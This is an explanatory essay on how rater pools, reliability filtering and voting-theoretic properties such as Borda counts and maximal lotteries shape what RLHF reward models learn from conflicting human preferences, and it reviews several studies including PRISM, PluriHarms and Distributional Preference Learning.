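Sarig and colleagues illustrate the problem with the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine contacted about 10 million people, received some 2.4 million replies and predicted a decisive win for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won easily. It had taken names from its own readership, telephone lists and clubs, which left out many poorer voters. Weighting by income might have helped correct for that. But later research suggests that most of the error arose because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to reply. Weighting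 by income could not have removed a bias against Roosevelt among the people who replied at each income level.

The political tilt that remained in Meta's balanced American subset suggests that something similar can happen in a rater pool. A developer could also weight by political leaning if it had reliable population figures and raters answered honestly, but Eckman and colleagues warn that raters sometimes give inaccurate information about themselves. Weighting cannot help when a group is missing altogether. Sarig and colleagues point out, for example, that a survey conducted only in the US cannot be adjusted to represent Canadians.

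The assumption would be safer if people with the same demographic characteristics made similar judgements. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much these characteristics help predict a person's ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American raters had given 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus the rater's ID number.

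When the model had seen other ratings by the same person, demographic characteristics improved its predictions, but the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding the characteristics to the ID number made no substantial difference. For new raters, the characteristics improved predictions negligibly over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain the discrepancy by showing that rare combinations of characteristics had identified individual raters. If only one rater was a Black man aged 35 to 39 without a college degree, the model could use that description to identify him and apply the rating patterns it had learned from him. The gains came mainly from such raters, with no consistent gain for people who shared their combination with many others. The study covered only four characteristics, which did not include politics or religion, though these may matter more on contested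 questions. It also covered only Americans, and its raters judged single texts rather than choosing between answers.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) finds a stronger but still limited relationship in survey data. Its personas, which describe real respondents, accounted for about 19% of the variation in those people's answers. When Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered as the same personas, the personas accounted for 70% and 73% of the variation in the models' answers. Using simulated raters to fill a group that has no real ones would therefore make its members appear much more alike than real people are.

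Weighting can correct a pool's average even when group membership is a weak predictor of individual choices. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer A, and each group is half of the population. Group membership then explains only 4% of the variation in people's choices. But if 90% of the raters come from the first group, 58% of the pool will prefer A, compared with 50% of the population, and weighting removes this difference. If both groups prefer A at the same rate, weighting reduces the effective sample size without correcting anything.

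### Grouping raters by what they value

Groups based on values may better match how people judge. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used this profile to predict the person's other ratings.

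The researchers measured how useful a description $g$ of a rater was by how much it reduced the prediction error:

$$I(g)=H(\text{rating}\mid\text{item})-H(\text{rating}\mid\text{item},g)$$

Here $H$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating. On each of the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings they were based on. Three of these datasets concern individual people, but in the fourth, ValuePrism, each "rater" is an abstract value, right or duty.

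Demographic characteristics generally added little, and the improvement was usually not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to political and social survey questions. Political affiliation was highly informative there, and demographics predicted answers better than value profiles did. The comparison favours profiles in one respect, because only profiles draw on a person's earlier ratings.

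Sorensen and colleagues then sorted raters into a few groups with similar profiles. Two groups kept 60% of the useful information in DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and 51% in OpinionQA. With eight groups, predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for each person. In OpinionQA, one group consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the profiles contained no demographic data. In DICES, each of four groups drew almost evenly from every demographic category, so matching the raters to a census would have done little to balance their tolerance for offensive or harmful text. On a third dataset, about hate speech, small numbers of groups kept much less of the information, so a few categories will not always be enough.

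Weighting by value group requires knowing how common each group is in the population, which no census records. A developer could estimate the shares by asking a representative sample of the public to rate a short list of conversations, just long enough to identify each person's group. The larger pool would still supply most of the training data. If 40% of the public but 70% of the raters were tolerant of offensive language, tolerant raters would get a weight of about 0.57 and the others a weight of 2. Sorensen and colleagues used their groups to predict ratings but did not test weighting by them.

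A profile of someone's values inferred from their ratings may be wrong, because several sets of values could explain the same choices. Sorensen and colleagues add that some people may not want a company to infer their values, and suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles.

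## Removing inconsistent raters: a 2026 re-analysis of two datasets

Weighting people's judgements, whether by demographic group or by values, assumes that each judgement expresses a real preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption and argues that developers need to know whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. If a rater has no view about a reply but has to score it anyway, the score isn't evidence of what the rater wants, however developers weight it.

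Ghafouri and colleagues re-analysed PRISM and a newer dataset, PluriHarms. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The details in their appendix support a smaller effect.

### Answers without opinions

In 1947, a market researcher named Sam Gill asked Americans about the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. About 70% claimed to have an opinion on it. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several real political issues, people's earlier answers barely predicted their later answers to the same questions. He concluded that many respondents had no stable opinion and answered only because someone had asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

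A person can also form a preference while answering, which psychologists call a constructed preference. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. A constructed preference reflects something the person cares about, but a different wording might have brought another concern to mind.

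These two explanations can be hard to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever come to mind. On that view, someone whose answers change may have real but mixed feelings rather than no opinion.

### Repeated replies in PRISM

PRISM's raters sometimes scored the same reply more than once. The researchers searched for very similar items to which one rater had given scores at least 15 points apart, and found 136 pairs. The replies were identical in only 65 of them. In 44 of those, the same model had also written both replies. The researchers sorted these 44 cases into four kinds of response:

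| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example of one rater's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must give a score | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
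| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 1 | Use it for training |

The 44 cases cannot show how common each kind of response is, because the researchers left out every repeat with close scores. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or factual questions, and a developer could drop greetings from the training data without losing any rater's judgements about values. Only four of the 44 cases concerned a moral or political subject, so PRISM offers little support for the paper's claim that these problems are common in judgements about values.

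Some of the inconsistencies may also come from how PRISM collected its scores. Raters scored replies alongside others, so the same polite greeting might get 100 next to three bad replies and 50 next to a better one. The two replies shown in later turns could also occasionally be identical, and a rater who sees two identical replies side by side may feel obliged to score one higher. One rater gave 100 and 50 to the same reply. It mentioned "better investing your money", but the message it answered had only thanked the model for its advice, so both copies probably came from the same conversation, perhaps even the same turn.

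### Two wordings of the same request

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful it would be for an AI model to help with each of 150 requests. Everyone rated all 150, so nobody gained influence by rating more than others. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for a question about trafficking children. A language model had written 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers mostly chose versions from the middle, where they expected people to disagree.

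No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. Raters' scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to the first of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the second.

Whether two requests are equivalent is a matter of judgement. In another pair, both requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it, but one specified "without exploiting them" and the other asked for detailed steps. A careful rater could score these differently. The average scores were 48 and 49, but 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, so some must have moved up and others down. These changes could reflect unstable judgements, but they could also mean that raters noticed different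 details.

Li and colleagues provide evidence that the ratings contain a good deal of stable information about individuals. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when given the group's average ratings instead. Ratings that were pure noise would not have improved its predictions. Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict each person was, but a representative sample should capture strictness too.

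### What the filter did

Random answers usually weaken a training signal without reversing it. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but all raters choose at random 30% of the time. A then wins 78% of the comparisons, and its lead in the reward model falls from about 2.2 points to 1.3. The effect is more serious if people who share an opinion answer at random more often than others do, because their opinion then loses influence relative to everyone else's.

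Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms does follow opinion in this way. To measure it without repeated requests, they had three language models sort the requests into themes and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For rater $a$ and theme $t$, they calculated

$$I_{a,t}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a}^{\mathrm{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the person's ratings within the theme. The denominator is the average variance across random sets of the same number of requests, drawn from everything that person rated. A ratio near 0 means the person gave similar scores throughout a theme, and a ratio near 1 means the scores varied about as much as in a random set. The researchers required at least five requests per theme, averaged each person's ratios and split the raters at the median, so their filter removes half of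 the pool.

The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the full pool's average by only about 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between the averages of the two equal halves. The abstract instead gives the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

The researchers measured the effect on majority verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Using only the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Using only the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, close to the published 18.6%, but the researchers do not explain how they calculated that figure.

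Removing a random half of the raters would also have flipped some verdicts. We would expect about six flips by chance if the share of people voting "harmful" were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the requests, and more if many requests split people nearly in half. Li and colleagues chose such borderline requests, so chance could account for a substantial part of the 17 flips.

More seriously, the ratio may not measure inconsistency. Suppose a dataset contains five requests about weapons and five about fraud, and each theme ranges from innocent to criminal. One rater gives 80 to everything about weapons and 20 to everything about fraud. Another gives 10 to the innocent requests and 90 to the criminal ones in both themes. The first rater's ratio is 0 and the second's is close to 1, so the filter would keep the first and remove the second, even though the second paid more attention to what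 each request asked for.

This could also explain why the consistent raters were stricter. Raters who object to any request that mentions self-harm will give high, uniform scores within that theme, while raters who object only to requests for instructions will give lower, more varied scores. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the second group's judgements as "permissive, unstable", but their measure does not distinguish instability from a different standard of harm. Repeating some of the requests would have made the difference much clearer.

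### Reliability as agreement with other raters

An older way to assess raters uses their agreement with one another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records. They wanted to estimate how often each observer was wrong when nobody knew the patient's true answer. Their method assumes that a true answer exists and repeats two steps, which Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* software sets out:

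1. Estimate the probability of each possible true answer, giving more influence to raters with low estimated error rates.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates again by comparing their answers with those probabilities.

The process can start from a majority vote and continues until the estimates settle. It works well when raters make independent mistakes about a question of fact, because a careless rater often disagrees with several careful ones.

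The method can fail badly when people disagree about values. Suppose five people label 20 jokes as offensive or harmless. Ten jokes are easy, and every careful rater labels them the same way. The other ten are about religion. Three secular raters find all of these harmless, and two religious raters find all of them offensive. One secular rater, C, is careless and mislabels four of the easy jokes.

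The table shows the estimates after the first round. For simplicity, it uses one accuracy figure per rater. It also adds one right and one wrong answer to each rater's record so that nobody scores 100%. The weight is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the rater's estimated accuracy.

| Rater | Matches with the majority | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, secular and careful | 20 of 20 | 95% | 3.04 |
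| C, secular and careless | 16 of 20 | 77% | 1.22 |
| D and E, religious and careful | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 |

D and E never make a careless mistake, but the method treats their answers as coin tosses and gives them less weight than C's. When it re-estimates the labels, the odds that a joke about religion is harmless become about 1,500 to 1, although the raters split three to two. Further rounds barely change this result. Dawid and Skene's full model estimates separate error rates for each true answer, but it would still misjudge D and E. If half of the easy jokes are offensive, it would estimate that D and E wrongly object to two-thirds of the jokes it labels harmless.

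In Coyne's terms, the method suits evidence about facts but not about a community's views. OpenAI's screening had a similar weakness, although it compared candidates with the company's researchers instead of with one another.

### Reliability as agreement with oneself

If D and E saw the jokes again a week later, they would presumably give the same answers, while C would make mistakes on different jokes. A test of self-consistency would therefore identify C as the unreliable rater. This test is fairer to minorities because a rater can pass it without sharing anyone else's opinion.

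Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time on average has about a one-in-five chance of falling below a 75% cutoff by chance.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that an answer means what the developer thinks. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass. One rater may also take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest interviewing raters or testing whether different groups interpret the same items differently.

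The opposite error, removing people with mixed views, may matter more for representation. A person who sees good arguments on both sides of a political question may choose A one week and B the next. The researchers accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on those choices as a weak preference. A strict consistency filter would remove such people and keep those with fixed opinions. On questions where much of the public is undecided, the remaining raters would look more certain than the public is.

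### Who remains after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues do not report the pool's demographic make-up before and after filtering. They did test whether the characteristics of 97 of the PluriHarms raters predicted their inconsistency ratios. Age, education, income, politics, religion and the other characteristics explained little, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency is not confined to particular demographic groups.

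However, a small coefficient can matter when the filter removes half of the raters. Other characteristics being equal, women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's on average, which is about half the standard deviation of the unexplained variation between raters (about 0.09). If half of a pool were women and the ratios followed a bell curve, a cut at the median would reduce women's share to about 40%. The estimate is uncertain, and the true difference could be zero or large enough to noticeably change who remains.

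The filter's effect on opinions is better documented. It kept the stricter half of the raters, so if permissive people are about as common in the public as they were among the original raters, the filtered pool underrepresents them on the question it is supposed to answer. A developer could use survey weights to restore the shares of women and men, but this would not necessarily restore the share of permissive raters. This is a realistic concern because Sorensen and colleagues found that groups with different tolerance for offensive or harmful text can have nearly the same demographic make-up.

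Consistency tests also cost more in broad pools. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five raters judge 2,000 items each. Repeating 5% of these adds $250 to a budget of $5,000 and provides 100 repeats per person. PRISM collected an average of about 49 scores per rater. Fifteen repeats for each of its 1,396 raters would have added almost 21,000 ratings, or 31%. A developer who wants to test everyone thoroughly therefore has a financial reason to hire fewer people and give each more work.

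### Reliability weights in reward models

Instead of removing people, a developer could multiply each rater's part of the training loss by a reliability score:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i R_i\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on rater $i$'s judgements, and $R_i$ combines results from tests such as repeated items and alternative wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues proposed this method but did not train a reward model with it. They call it an open question whether weighting or filtering would improve a reward model.

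*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies how to assess and motivate people who provide preference data, and its experiments use four existing datasets. For at least two of them, trained preference models estimate the probability that one answer is preferred to another. This makes it easy to test an assessment method on many comparisons. But a single probability for each pair does not identify the people behind it, so such experiments cannot show whether low reliability scores would go mainly to members of a minority.

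Reliability weights can shift influence between groups even when nobody intends it. If two equally large groups have average reliability scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the second gets 40% of the influence instead of 50%. A developer can prevent this by comparing raters only with others in their group. For rater $i$ in group $s$, the weight could be

$$w_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\cdot\frac{P_s}{S_s}\cdot\frac{R_i}{\bar R_s}$$

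Here $1/n_i$ gives raters equal votes, $P_s/S_s$ is the post-stratification weight, and $\bar R_s$ is the group's average reliability score. Careful raters count for more within each group, while the group's total influence stays at its population share. However, a group whose members answer less consistently contributes more noise. The developer would also have to choose groups that capture the relevant disagreement, such as strict and permissive raters in PluriHarms, and estimate how common each group is among the public.

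## What equal votes add up to: the Borda count result

Once a developer has decided how much weight to give each rater, training still has to turn conflicting judgements into one score per answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, under idealised conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting method. This method can pass over an answer that most raters put first, and its result can change depending on which other answers the raters saw.

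### The theorem and its proof

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The most important example here is the rater's identity, which the ordinary training loss leaves out.

In an election by Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that the voter places lower. For answers to a prompt, let $p(y,z)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$. The Borda count of $y$ is then its average share against all the candidate answers:

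$$\mathrm{BC}(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}p(y,z)$$

where $m$ is the number of candidates and an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win. An answer that nearly everyone prefers to every alternative has a count close to 1.

The theorem rests on three conditions. There are enough comparisons to reveal every share $p(y,z)$ exactly, the developer compares every pair equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives to others. The proof, in the short form given by Halpern and colleagues, has four steps:

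1. Write the Bradley–Terry loss for one prompt as a sum over all pairs of answers.
2. Work out how the loss changes with the score of one answer, $r(y)$. Each rival $z$ contributes $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-p(y,z)$, the predicted share minus the real one.
3. At the minimum these contributions add up to zero, so $\sum_z p(y,z)=\sum_z\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. The model may be wrong about individual pairs, but it predicts each answer's total number of wins correctly.
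4. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the third step to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The same proof holds when raters are weighted. If each rater's part of the loss is multiplied by their weight, and all raters spread their comparisons over the pairs in the same way, $p(y,z)$ becomes a weighted share. The Borda count still determines the winner, but each person's number of ballots is proportional to their weight.

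Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. If one rater prefers an answer to 90% of the candidates and another prefers it to 30%, the answer gets 0.9 from the first and 0.3 from the second. No rater can contribute more than 1, however strongly they feel.

### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with five people who rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. The table shows how many people prefer the colour in each row to the colour in each column.

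| | Red | Blue | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins by 7 to 6, although three of the five people put blue first. Blue also beats each of the other colours head-to-head, by three votes to two. Voting theorists call an alternative that wins every head-to-head vote a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, and the Borda count does not always choose it.

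Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these preferences gives red a score about 0.31 higher than blue's. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. The prediction is too high because red's single score also has to reflect its unanimous win over green. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is 0.1, as in the earlier example, training multiplies the odds of red over blue by about 20.

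Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the prediction with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They simulated 2,048 comparisons by people with these preferences, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning without a penalty. The resulting model named red as its favourite colour almost every time.

### The candidate answers as a hidden weight

If the developer removes green from the list, blue beats red by three votes to two. Nobody has changed their mind about red or blue, and green was nobody's first choice. But red loses the five wins it had over green, while blue loses only three.

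How often green appears also matters. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison at random, and a share $g$ of the draws are green. Red's count minus blue's is then

$$0.5\,g-0.1$$

so red wins when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and blue wins when it makes up less. The same five people, with equal votes, can produce either result.

Rater weights can have the same effect. If all three colours are equally common, blue wins only when its supporters hold more than two-thirds of the total weight. If raters see only red and blue, the threshold drops to half. An auditor who checked only the rater pool would find 60% support for blue in both cases, and could not predict the winner without knowing which other colours the raters had seen.

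Adding near-identical answers changes the mix in the same way. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of red to the original three colours, and raters are indifferent between the paraphrases. Green is now one candidate in six, and blue wins. The paraphrases hurt red because comparisons with them replace some of its comparisons against green, which it wins easily.

This is a practical concern because language models often write several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that weights each answer by its uniqueness. The weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to that answer than to any other candidate, so answers with many similar candidates count less. The developer still has to choose a measure of similarity, and different measures may give different winners.

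The method of contrasting answers that Zhang and colleagues used for Community Alignment also changes the mix of answers that raters compare. Adding a traditional answer to a set of secular ones may change which secular answer ranks highest. A developer who adopts the method should therefore check whether the number of contrasting answers shown to raters affects how the other answers rank.

How a developer prepares the data can replace the Borda count with another voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair, the reward model follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head votes they win. In the colour example, blue wins two, red one and green none, so a step that looks like noise removal would reverse the result.

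### What happens in a real reward model

Dai and Fleisig's caution that RLHF differs from an election applies to all of these results. The theorem assumes that the shares for every pair are known, but in PRISM a single person judged each conversation. A real reward model's scores also cannot be set independently, because the same parameters produce the scores for all prompts and answers. These shared parameters are how the model can score an answer that no rater has seen.

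The Borda count guarantees that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, may rank the preferred answer lower, even when it is fitted to every rater's complete ranking of the candidates.

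An example with invented features, based on their proof, shows how this can happen. Suppose the only features are humour and the use of examples. Answer A has three units of humour and two of examples, B has two of each, and C has one of each. Sixty per cent of raters like humour and like examples even more, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% dislike humour and do not care about examples, so they rank them C, B, A.

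Each answer also has a near-copy with very slightly less humour, and the copy of C has very slightly more examples too. Every rater prefers this copy to C, the majority because it has more examples and the minority because it has less humour. But the training loss depends mostly on the large differences between A, B and C. The best fit spaces their scores evenly, about 0.27 apart, by giving humour a weight of about 0.27 and examples almost none. The model therefore scores the copy of C below C, even though every rater prefers the copy.

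Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a wide class of loss functions, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common one would not remove it. They designed a different method, based on the Copeland rule, that always respects unanimous preferences and ranks an answer first if a majority of raters do. However, they describe their results as theoretical and did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods. The failure in the example involves two almost identical answers, and the proof does not show how often a large reward model, which learns its own features, makes such errors. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that suitable weights in the Bradley–Terry loss can restore the guarantee.

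Dong and colleagues examine what happens as a reward model's features become richer. "Representation" in their title refers to these features, not to how well raters represent a population. They start with three answers. Two-thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. Such a cycle can arise even when each rater ranks the answers consistently.

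A two-thirds majority calls for a lead of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 points. The leads around the cycle should therefore add up to 2.08. But any three scores give

$$\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)+\big(r(y_2)-r(y_3)\big)+\big(r(y_3)-r(y_1)\big)=0$$

so no set of scores can match all three majorities. If the features are too crude to distinguish the first answer from the third, the model does not register the cycle, but it also loses information about what raters prefer.

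The researchers split the model's avoidable error into one part from answers that the features cannot distinguish and another from preferences that no single score can reproduce. In experiments with simulated preferences and with people's ratings of jokes and sushi, richer features reduced the first part and increased the second. The total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

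The experiments probably found a best number of features because of imperfect fitting or limited data. With unlimited data and perfect training, extra features should never increase a model's total error, because the model can ignore them. The analysis does give good reason to doubt that a more capable reward model will resolve disagreement among raters, since it may distinguish the answers better and still have no consistent way to rank them.

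### What comparisons leave out

Neither the Borda count nor a majority vote records how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for low-income students. A few customers need this information to work out how to afford college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

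Suppose 20% of students gain 10 points from the grant information and 80% lose 1 point. The average gain is 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against the information. Survey weights would not necessarily help. If low-income students are 30% of the target population, a perfectly weighted pool would still reject the information by 70% to 30%.

The Borda count gives the same ranking as average benefit when raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. This condition is plausible when disagreement is mostly random error, but it fails in the Pell Grant example because one answer affects a minority far more than the other answers do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They see some benefit in ignoring how strongly people feel, since a model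 that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), as summarised by Halpern and colleagues, calculated how much average benefit RLHF can lose. The model assumes that each person gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses answer $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(y)-u(z)))$, where $u$ is the value to that person and $\eta$ measures how closely choices follow values. At $\eta=10$, someone who values $y$ 0.1 more than $z$ chooses $y$ 73% of the time.

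Distortion measures the loss. It is the average benefit of the best possible policy divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. For large $\eta$, the distortion of RLHF without a penalty is at least about $\eta$ and at most proportional to $\eta^2$. No method that uses a single comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about $\eta/2$.

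An example with two answers shows why every method has this difficulty. Let $\eta$ be 10. One person in ten values answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the others value A at 0 and B at 0.025. B wins about 50.6% of the comparisons, but A's average benefit is more than four times as large. A population that was almost indifferent between the answers could have produced the same comparisons, so the developer cannot tell how much the choice matters. These are worst-case figures and do not measure the loss in any existing assistant.

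More information about each person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some simplified models, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is. A developer could then choose an answer with broad appeal over one that divides people. The method requires linking both choices to the same person, which is another reason to keep the pseudonymous codes that connect comparisons to raters. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strong their preference is.

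Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect disagreement without such codes. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, and withheld the labels showing which was which. When one version of the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, the text of the conversations accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% with the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% with both. The drop correctly indicated that something outside the text was affecting the judgements.

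They then ranked answers by the low end of each range, which penalises answers that met strong opposition in some judgements. On prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking by the low end reduced this to 13%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons by only two percentage points. This method suits dangerous requests, but on a moral question it could give a small group of strongly opposed raters something close to a veto.

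### Arrow's theorem and maximal lotteries

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some of these problems are unavoidable. With three or more alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, the group ranking does too.
- The order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.
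- No single person always determines the result.

Green's effect on red and blue shows that the Borda count breaks the condition about two alternatives. Arrow's theorem applies to an idealised reward model because the model's scores amount to a ranking. The theorem is less informative about real RLHF, because a method that must fail for some conceivable set of preferences may still work well for the preferences raters actually have.

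Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose avoiding the theorem by choosing probabilities instead of a ranking. Their method, the maximal lottery, finds a policy that raters would prefer at least half the time, on average, to any rival policy:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;z\sim\pi'}\big[p(y,z)\big]$$

If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always gives that answer. In the colour example it chooses blue, with or without green on the list. If the majorities form a cycle, it gives more than one answer, each with some probability. Suppose Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Each colour beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the policy gives each a probability of one-third. All three have the same Borda count, so small accidents in training would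 determine which one RLHF favoured.

Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that, given certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, maximal lotteries are the only method that meets adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. A single answer will rarely beat every other possible text, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that the approach still makes sense. For example, each summary in a group of good summaries of the French Revolution might beat every summary outside the group.

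Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, a family of methods named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory. These methods replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts which one raters would prefer. Because the preference model does not give each answer a fixed score, it can represent a cycle. The policy then improves by competing against its own answers.

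In the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested, the policy writes several answers, and each earns a reward equal to its average probability of beating the others. This is a Borda count in which the candidates change during training. If the policy starts by naming the three colours equally often, red earns the most and green the least, so the policy names green less and less. Once green falls below a fifth of the answers, blue earns more than red and begins to replace it.

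Their experiment produced the expected results. The model trained by Nash learning almost always chose blue, whether or not green was available, and chose each colour about a third of the time when preferences formed a cycle. With the same cyclic preferences, the RLHF model always chose one colour. But the test was very simple. The Nash method took the preference shares directly from the simulated data, while RLHF had to learn a reward model, so the experiment does not show how errors in a learned preference model would affect the result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite two studies of text summarisation in which Nash methods outperformed RLHF, but a language model judged the summaries in both.

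Nash learning also has the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$. This is at most half of RLHF's, but the loss can still be large because the method uses only comparisons. In the earlier case with two answers, it would also choose B.

Maximal lotteries have other drawbacks. Users may get different answers to the same question, which is harmless in a request for a poem but hard to justify in advice about who qualifies for a benefit. Adding exact duplicates of an answer does not affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding very close paraphrases can. Comparing answers in pairs also takes more computation. Eight answers require 28 comparisons with a preference model, but only eight scores with a reward model.

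The most serious problem for representation is that a narrow majority can decide everything. If 51% of raters put the same answer first, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%. If the same 51% agree on every contested question, the other 49% never get the answer they prefer. Proportional methods, which give each group of raters a share of the probability, are designed to prevent this.

### The case for a compromise

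In the colour example, the two people who lost the majority vote rank blue last, while everyone ranks red first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with strong but divided support. A company whose assistant gives much the same answer to millions of people may reasonably prefer broadly acceptable answers, especially on political and religious questions.

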